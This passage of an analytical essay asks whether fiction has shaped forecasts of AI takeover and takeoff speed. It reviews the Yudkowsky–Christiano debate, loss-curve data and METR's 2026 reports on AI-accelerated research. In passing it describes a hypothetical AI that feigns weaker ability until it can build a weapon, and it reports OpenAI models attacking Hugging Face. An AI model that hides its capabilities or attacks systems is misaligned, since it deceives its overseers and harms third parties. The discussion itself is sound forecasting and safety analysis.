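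Comparing different forms of fiction could also help. Suppose chronicles handle slow change much better than films do, so that slow takeovers score 0.3 in chronicles. The sceptical authors would then make 56% of their chronicles middling and 38% slow. If real chronicles were no slower than real films, that would suggest that chronicle writers did not expect slow takeovers. The comparison assumes that chronicle writers and film writers have similar beliefs, which is doubtful, because someone who expects a slow catastrophe has an obvious reason to choose the chronicle.

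### From what authors believe to what is true

Even a perfect measurement of authors' beliefs would be weak evidence about real takeovers. In 2012, someone at the British Library asked the novelist Iain Banks about the future, and he replied that it was a "very common mistake" to imagine that science-fiction writers know anything about it. Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*, by a writer who shared the stage with him, recounts the exchange.

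Sarma and colleagues credit science fiction with predictive value for sudden breaks from existing trends, noting that writers explored cyberspace, ubiquitous social media and the attention economy before they existed. However, in a 2009 essay for the magazine Locus, the science-fiction scholar Gary Westfahl attributes successes like these to the law of averages, since writers have made thousands of predictions and a few were bound to come true. Sarma and colleagues' examples also concern which technologies arrived, not how long the change took. A novelist could foresee cyberspace and still be wrong by decades about how long people would take to adopt it.

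The absence of a timescale from fiction is therefore no evidence for or against it. Films rarely show characters looking for a parking space, which is very common in real life, or commuting by unicycle, which is very rare. Viewers know this from experience, so the films don't mislead them. Nobody has experienced an AI takeover, which makes it easier to mistake what is missing from films for what is unlikely to happen.

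The rule is an approximation. In the table, sudden stories are scarcer when authors think sudden takeovers unlikely, so the scarcity of these stories is weak evidence of what authors believe, and their beliefs are weak evidence about the world. The rule would also fail for a timescale that suits a plot well. A three-week takeover would be easy to dramatize, so if no author had ever written one, it would be reasonable to ask what authors knew or believed about such takeovers.

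### Correcting too far

Bostrom's advice to raise the probability of dull futures can turn into a habit of believing whatever films leave out. Westfahl did something similar, partly in fun. He listed seven fallacies behind the failed predictions of older science fiction, rejected current predictions that seemed to repeat them, and suggested that very different predictions were likely to be right. One is the "Fallacy of Drama", the assumption that major changes happen quickly and noticeably, through one event or one person. His counterexample is that between the 1950s and the 1970s Americans came to accept unmarried couples living together, although no heroine led a campaign for it.

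Westfahl borrowed the method from Jack Smith, a newspaper columnist who took outlandish tabloid predictions every year and "counter-predicted" that they would not happen. Smith was always right because each tabloid prediction described one very specific event, and his counter-prediction covered every other outcome. A specific counter-prediction loses that advantage. Westfahl, for example, guessed that Western schools would go back to teaching the slide rule, and nearly eighteen years later they have not. Like Smith's counter-predictions, rejecting the idea of a thirty-year robot war leaves every other possibility open, without favouring three seconds over three centuries.

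He also counted asteroid impacts as an example of the Fallacy of Drama, but his evidence was an expert's estimate that the odds of a massive impact in the near future were about one hundred million to one. That estimate is a good reason not to worry much about asteroids, whether or not Hollywood has made films about them.

People also disagree about which timescale is the dramatic one. Bostrom treated sudden extinction as too dull for a film, while Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (2024) treats a sudden takeoff as typical Hollywood. It compares such a takeoff to *The Imitation Game*, in which Alan Turing has an idea in a bar, races back to his machine and breaks the German codes in less than three minutes. Turing and his colleagues actually spent months refining their methods, and thousands of people worked on the codes. The two positions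 are compatible, because Bostrom's concerns the end of humanity and the other concerns the growth of AI. But they show that a critic can use resemblance to a film against either a fast catastrophe or a slow one, depending on which of these timescales the critic considers.

The stronger part of Understanding AI's argument is based on the work needed to build AI models, not on films. Meta credited 736 people with helping create its Llama 3.1 models, compared with around 170 for Llama 2, which suggested that each generation of AI would still need a large staff and months of work. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so this evidence is weaker than it was in 2024. New facts about AI research can strengthen or weaken this kind of argument, but not the argument that a prediction sounds like *The Imitation Game*.

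The forum post *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* suggests asking whether a prediction could be the plot of a successful book or film, whether it would mean living in interesting times, and whether it is supposed to come true within three or four decades. If all three answers are yes, the post recommends a little more scepticism. Its best example compares the pace of the film *Contagion* (2011) with that of Covid-19. In the film, people die within 48 hours of infection and the virus spreads to every country within weeks. Covid-19 usually took at least two weeks to kill, and about four months to cause lockdowns around the world. But the test would also have flagged a correct prediction in 1938 that scientists would, within seven years, build a bomb able to destroy a city.

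The usual reply to the charge of overcorrection is that Bostrom's argument applies only to judgements that really came from stories. The formula shows why this condition matters. Suppose someone has simply absorbed the sceptical authors' library, and so thinks there is an 82% chance that a takeover would be middling. Dividing each probability by its plot score, then rescaling them to add up to 100%, lowers that figure to 20%. This removes the effect of the plot, but the result is only what the authors believed.

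Suppose an engineer has studied how long it takes to build factories and shut down networks, and puts the chance of a takeover at middling speed at 60%, with 20% each for sudden and slow. The same correction would unjustifiably cut the 60% to about 8%, since the pacing filter did not affect the engineer's estimate.

People often don't know where their intuitions came from. Most of the Budapest students who said that science fiction had not influenced them had already brought it up themselves. One way to check an estimate is to ask people for their reasons and consider which ones they would still give if nobody had ever made a film about AI. They would still say "Replacing the power grid would take years." They might not say "It just seems more realistic that people would fight back for a while," although someone could defend that view with examples of real people fighting back in wars and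 occupations.

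## Whether storytelling shaped the debate on takeoff speed

People have argued since the 1960s about how fast AI might outgrow human ability, and many have published their reasons. The debate is therefore a good place to look for beliefs about timescales that came from stories. However, a plot constrains the timescale of takeoff less than that of takeover or its aftermath.

### Good and Vinge

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument for a fast takeoff in a 1965 article. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it curious that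 this point was seldom made outside science fiction, and added that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. He later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Good did not say how long the explosion would last. Vernor Vinge, a novelist who taught mathematics and computer science, was more specific in a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and thought the change might seem to people to happen in the blink of an eye. He reasoned from evolution that natural selection tests solutions on living animals, whereas people can test them in their heads, thousands of times faster. He thought a mind that ran such tests even faster would leave people as far behind as people had left other animals.

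Vinge also pointed to Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, a story about intelligent cells, to illustrate the major changes happening within hours. So one of the founding papers on fast takeoff used fiction to convey speed. But Vinge thought science-fiction writers had been among the first to notice the problem because they ran into what he called an opaque wall when they tried to imagine the further future in detail.

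### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in front of thousands of blog readers. Scott Alexander, one of those readers, describes the exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected AI to develop as industry had, with many inventors building on one another's work over decades or centuries. Gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, and industrialisation did not happen at any single moment. Yudkowsky expected more computing power and the AI's own contributions to take it from roughly human ability to superintelligence in a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting.

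Christiano revived the gradual view in 2018, although he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He forecast that world output would double in four years before it doubled in one, reasoning that anyone who can build an impressive technology could usually have built a slightly worse but still useful version a little earlier. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so on this view AI should visibly disrupt the economy before it becomes overwhelming.

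Yudkowsky had practical objections to using the economy as a test. Regulators can keep a useful product off the market for years, but an AI does not need their approval to cause a catastrophe. An AI might also hide its abilities. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon. Its best plan is to pretend to be less capable for a year, and economists would see little unusual growth in that time.

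He also doubted that the underlying progress would be smooth. A country either has a nuclear bomb or doesn't, and the Wright brothers did not succeed by enlarging an aeroplane that almost flew. His favourite example was the evolution of humans from apes. Brains had grown for hundreds of millions of years without much effect on the world, and then one more increase brought language, mathematics and spacecraft. That change took about seven million of the roughly 500 million years since complex animals appeared. If AI research, which began in the mid-1950s, followed the same proportions, the equivalent stage would take about a year.

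Christiano admitted that this comparison was awkward for him. He answered that evolution had not been selecting apes for science or technology, so it could leave large improvements unused for a long time. Alexander compares this to a company with brilliant products and no sales department. When somebody sets one up, sales soar overnight, but only because the managers had overlooked something obvious. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their products useful and should pick up such improvements as they go. Yudkowsky accepted that training AI for general ability could produce a different curve from evolution's, but he saw no reason to assume the curve would be gentle.

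### The argument about self-improvement

The deepest disagreement concerned AI that improves AI. Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at this will exist before AI that is great at it, so growth should speed up gradually. Yudkowsky disagreed, comparing the feedback to a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny change in the number of neutrons each generation produces has enormous effects. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting size over 10,000 generations; at 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. He thought the gap between mediocre and great self-improvement might last a month, or even an hour.

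Alexander did not find the comparison convincing, since an AI has no equivalent of losing neutrons. He preferred to ask whether each breakthrough comes sooner than the last. A smarter researcher works faster, but the easiest discoveries have already been made. If the first breakthrough takes a year and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, even an endless series would be over within 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or five years. If each takes 20% longer than the one before, the tenth alone takes more than five years. These percentages are only illustrations, but nearly the whole dispute about self-improvement depends on whether the real figure is above or below 100%.

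Yudkowsky and Christiano could not settle their debate over takeoff speed by analogy. Yudkowsky cited Bitcoin, nuclear weapons and AlphaGo, which suddenly surpassed earlier Go programs, while Christiano cited ships, computers and chess programs, which improved steadily. Alexander calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and parodies it with a player who says that AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle.

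Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a prediction on which they disagreed, because Yudkowsky also expected steady growth until shortly before everyone died. They eventually found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where Yudkowsky thought an early AI success was somewhat more likely than Christiano did. Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. That is a small point in Yudkowsky's favour, but a gradual takeoff could also include a good result at mathematics.

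Later researchers have put the disagreement into models of computing power, which are easier to criticize precisely than a story because a critic can say which number is wrong. In the model from Davidson's Open Philanthropy report, AI that automates part of the research improves algorithms, which lets AI automate more of it. The speed of takeoff depends heavily on how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, it takes to automate all cognitive work than to automate the first 20%. Takeoff is quick if it takes ten times as much and much slower if it takes a hundred thousand times as much.

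### Three hypotheses about fiction

Fiction could have influenced these positions in at least two ways, or hardly at all.

| Hypothesis | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Fiction made sudden takeoff seem more likely | People who expect it rely on stories, or lose confidence when they have to argue without them |
| Fiction made a contest that people can join seem more likely | People prefer moderate speeds because these leave them something to do, whatever they think about the technology |
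| Fiction mattered little | The published reasons work without any story, and people change their estimates when new data arrive |

The case that sudden takeoffs in fiction influenced the debate begins with Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which calls the AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage the "stereotyped image" of catastrophe. Christiano does not say where the stereotype came from, and he is describing a takeover as well as a takeoff. Films are an obvious possible source. Skynet outgrows its makers within weeks, and audiences have seen many other machines become dangerous almost at once because screenwriters want to reach the conflict quickly.

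Fiction supplied vocabulary and drew attention to the subject. Vinge made "singularity" the usual word for the moment when superhuman intelligence arrives, and Yudkowsky has said that he met the idea as a teenager in a collection of Vinge's stories. Conclusions that depend on a story are much harder to find. Good's argument rests only on the premise that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design machines. Vinge's argument about evolution would be just as strong without its reference to *Blood Music*, and in his own novels he invented laws of physics to keep superhuman minds away from most of the action.

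Attention could still have affected conclusions indirectly. If people who enjoyed stories about sudden superintelligence were more likely to join the debate, the share of participants who expected it would rise even if each of them reasoned carefully. Nobody seems to have good figures on this. Hanson's example gives some reason for doubt, because he reached the gradual view while working on an idea just as familiar from science fiction, copying human brains into computers. Alexander calls Hanson's book about it "science-fiction-esque".

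A comment by Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, fits the second hypothesis. In the comment, reprinted on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that some people nod along with Christiano because a gradual takeoff gives them a more comprehensible world in which "they can imagine themselves doing useful things". A plot requires something similar of its characters. However, Arnold was talking about wishful thinking and did not mention fiction. He also did not think the gradual world was safer, since the situation could keep changing while people tried to carry out a plan, and crude AI systems might kill everyone before any superintelligence appeared.

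A fast takeoff also gives people heroic roles. In Alexander's account, the first team to build the AI would have complete control of the process and could save the world without persuading any government, provided it had already solved the technical problems. A screenwriter would find that easier to use than Christiano's version, where many governments and companies compete and no one is in charge. If people chose their views to give themselves a good role, it is not obvious which speed they would choose.

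The third hypothesis fits the published record best. The main arguments concern feedback, evolution, economic growth and the history of inventions, and someone who had never seen a film could follow them all. Argument also seems to have changed some minds. Alexander reports that after the 2021 debate, forecasters on the website Metaculus lowered their probability for Christiano's prediction about world output by about four points, to 69%. In a separate survey on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median moved from 5 to 7.

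Even so, published arguments are an incomplete record of why people believe things. With so many analogies available, a person might find the nuclear bomb more convincing than the steam engine for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as a lifetime of films, and their published arguments would look the same. The record suggests that fiction influenced the debate's vocabulary and what people paid attention to. It gives little reason to think that fiction determined the main participants' conclusions, but it cannot rule out a smaller effect on which arguments they found persuasive.

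### Resemblance to a plot as an accusation

People on each side have accused the other of expecting something out of a film. In his 2021 exchange with Tallinn, Yudkowsky said that a young and not very clever AI running loose on the internet felt like a writer's "science-fiction plot", one that a sensible AI would avoid starting. He objected to the idea of a contest in which a machine makes an early mistake and people get a chance to respond.

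Critics of sudden takeoff make a similar accusation, that the breakthrough it depends on resembles fiction. The Understanding AI article that compared such a takeoff to *The Imitation Game* objected to the idea that one flash of insight could do the work of thousands of people. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who expect a long period of intermediate AI, put the word "stories" in the title of their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. Their main complaint is that hardly any evidence could count against the pair's prediction of doom, but the title also suggests that the prediction belongs with fiction.

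Saying that a forecast sounds like a film does not settle whether it is right. Films often contain both sudden inventions and long fights, so almost any forecast resembles part of one. The resemblance is evidence against a forecast only if false forecasts sound like films more often than true ones do. Suppose 60% of false forecasts and 40% of true ones sound like films. Someone who gave a forecast even odds should then lower its probability to 40% on learning that it sounds like a film. Nobody has measured the real percentages, and doing so would be difficult because people disagree about what sounds like a film.

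Events have already shown how unreliable the accusation is. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. They were not trying to take over the world, but the incident was much closer to the plot that Yudkowsky had found too much like fiction than to an AI that hides until it is certain of success. In the same passage, though, he suspected himself of expecting events to be too orderly, and said that an early, chaotic failure of some other kind might happen first. His forecast was better where he allowed for this bias than where he doubted a scenario because it sounded like a story.

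### Loss curves, then and now

The best new evidence on takeoff speed concerns perplexity, a measure that the two sides were already arguing about in 2021. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A model with a perplexity of 4 is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower loss is better.

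In the 2021 discussion, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity on a standard collection of text. Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have predicted from the trend what the models would be able to do at each level. Alexander offers an invented example in which a model is useless at a perplexity of 80 and can take over the world at 79, so that gradual progress in perplexity hides a sudden jump in ability. Christiano answered that he was happy to predict gradual change in other measures, such as revenue or jobs, and that Yudkowsky should suggest a different measure if he thought those were the wrong ones.

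Five years later OpenAI published its own figures. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards and released the company's results as a first step. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the results for the research organisation METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14%.

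This is a sharp bend in the kind of curve that gradualists had cited for its smoothness. But several people doubt that it reflects a general speed-up in AI:

- The forum user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once.
- The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, who thinks this possible but unlikely.
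- Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants.

Kaplan's point affects how to interpret the seven-times figure. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Models became far more useful in those years, mostly through later training. If ability can grow a lot while the loss curve stays almost flat, a curve seven times as steep does not mean that ability is growing seven times as fast.

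No one can yet infer dangerous abilities from the curve, either. When OpenAI published it, Yudkowsky commented that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". He had made the same objection in 2021. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that Pachocki himself concedes much of it: perplexity is detached from tests of what a model can do, and nobody knows how low it can go.

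### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Loss shows how quickly models improve at prediction, but the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky also depended on how much AI contributes to that improvement. METR spent eleven weeks investigating this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's researchers estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Different analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. The researchers tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

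Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence its researchers found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If the estimate is right, individual researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps:

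1. Better models come from more computing power and from better algorithms. If better algorithms account for the whole doubling, they must be improving about two to three times as fast as before.
2. Better algorithms depend on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only the work speeds up, progress grows with the square root of the work. Two to three times the progress then takes four to nine times the work.
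3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more work again. Cotra's rough figure is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra argues that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation raises Alexander's question about breakthroughs in another form, because researchers get faster while ideas get harder. Cotra calculates how much extra work the present pace would require, but the extrapolation also depends on AI continuing to add work faster than the ideas get harder.

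The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI caused the acceleration. In a comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist argues that progress at OpenAI and Anthropic has sped up about twofold, but only once at each company and at different times. Progress at OpenAI sped up in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding assistants were still too weak to explain that. Progress at Anthropic sped up in late 2025, possibly because it adopted the same method later. If so, the doubling was a single step and would not compound.

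Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) supports part of this. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models. A further doubling at either company without a new method to explain it would be much better evidence that AI is driving its own progress.

Some improvements to algorithms help only when the training run is very large, so part of what looks like better software may come from more computing power, which AI researchers cannot increase just by thinking faster. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of four in a run 100,000 times larger. He concludes that this dependence on scale counts against an explosion driven by software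 alone, but probably only a little, given how companies are likely to measure their progress.

### What forecasters now expect

Forecasts moved quickly during 2026. In February, Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* used only eight parameters and put near-complete automation of AI research six years away. By November, after METR's report on Anthropic came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* defines this milestone as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. They also calculated that AI was already speeding up progress as much as *AI 2027* had predicted it would five months later.

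Erdil, one of the writers who objected to "stories of doom", remains more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. They agreed that the difference was not large and that either figure was high enough to require a plan.

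Christiano now expects very fast progress for a gradualist. In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. This is hard to reconcile with his old test, which requires world output to double over four years before it doubles faster. Output has not come close to doubling in four years, and if such an AI transformed the economy soon after it arrived, there would be no time for the slow doubling to come first. However, output might take years to respond to such an AI.

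His other prediction has held up better. AI that is mediocre at improving AI seems to have come before AI that is great at it, and the companies themselves have told the public about it. Alexander describes a fast takeoff as one that comes while conventional wisdom still holds that transformative AI is thirty years away. But if the forecasts for 2027 are right, the mediocre stage will have lasted perhaps a year or two, and Yudkowsky always doubted that it would last five.

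None of these measurements shows a takeoff lasting hours, and none rules one out later. The forecasts imply a takeoff of months to years, which Bostrom would have called moderate and which would also suit a novel's plot. The forecasters based their estimates on benchmark scores, loss curves and surveys of research staff. Several also changed their estimates within days of a new report, as the third hypothesis predicts.

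### From takeoff to takeover

Christiano gives different probabilities to faster AI progress and AI takeover, and the first does not by itself imply the second. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports the lower figure, which is for takeover. If a takeover within the year required the kind of AI to which Christiano gives a one-in-three chance, his figures would imply about a 30% chance that such AI would take over once it existed. This calculation is only an illustration, since he might be including routes to takeover that need less powerful systems.

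That 30% depends on the AI's goals, what it can access, whether it can hide its intentions and how well people have prepared, none of which a loss curve measures. Some of these may get worse as progress speeds up, because people will have less time to test each model before the next one arrives. But two companies with identical loss curves could face very different risks if only one monitored its models closely.

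The measurements are even less informative about how long a takeover would last. METR's data cover how quickly models get better at predicting code and completing tasks. An AI that reached a given level in February 2027 might then take three seconds or three years to gain control, or might need the cooperation of half the world's governments, and its loss on code prediction would be the same in each case.
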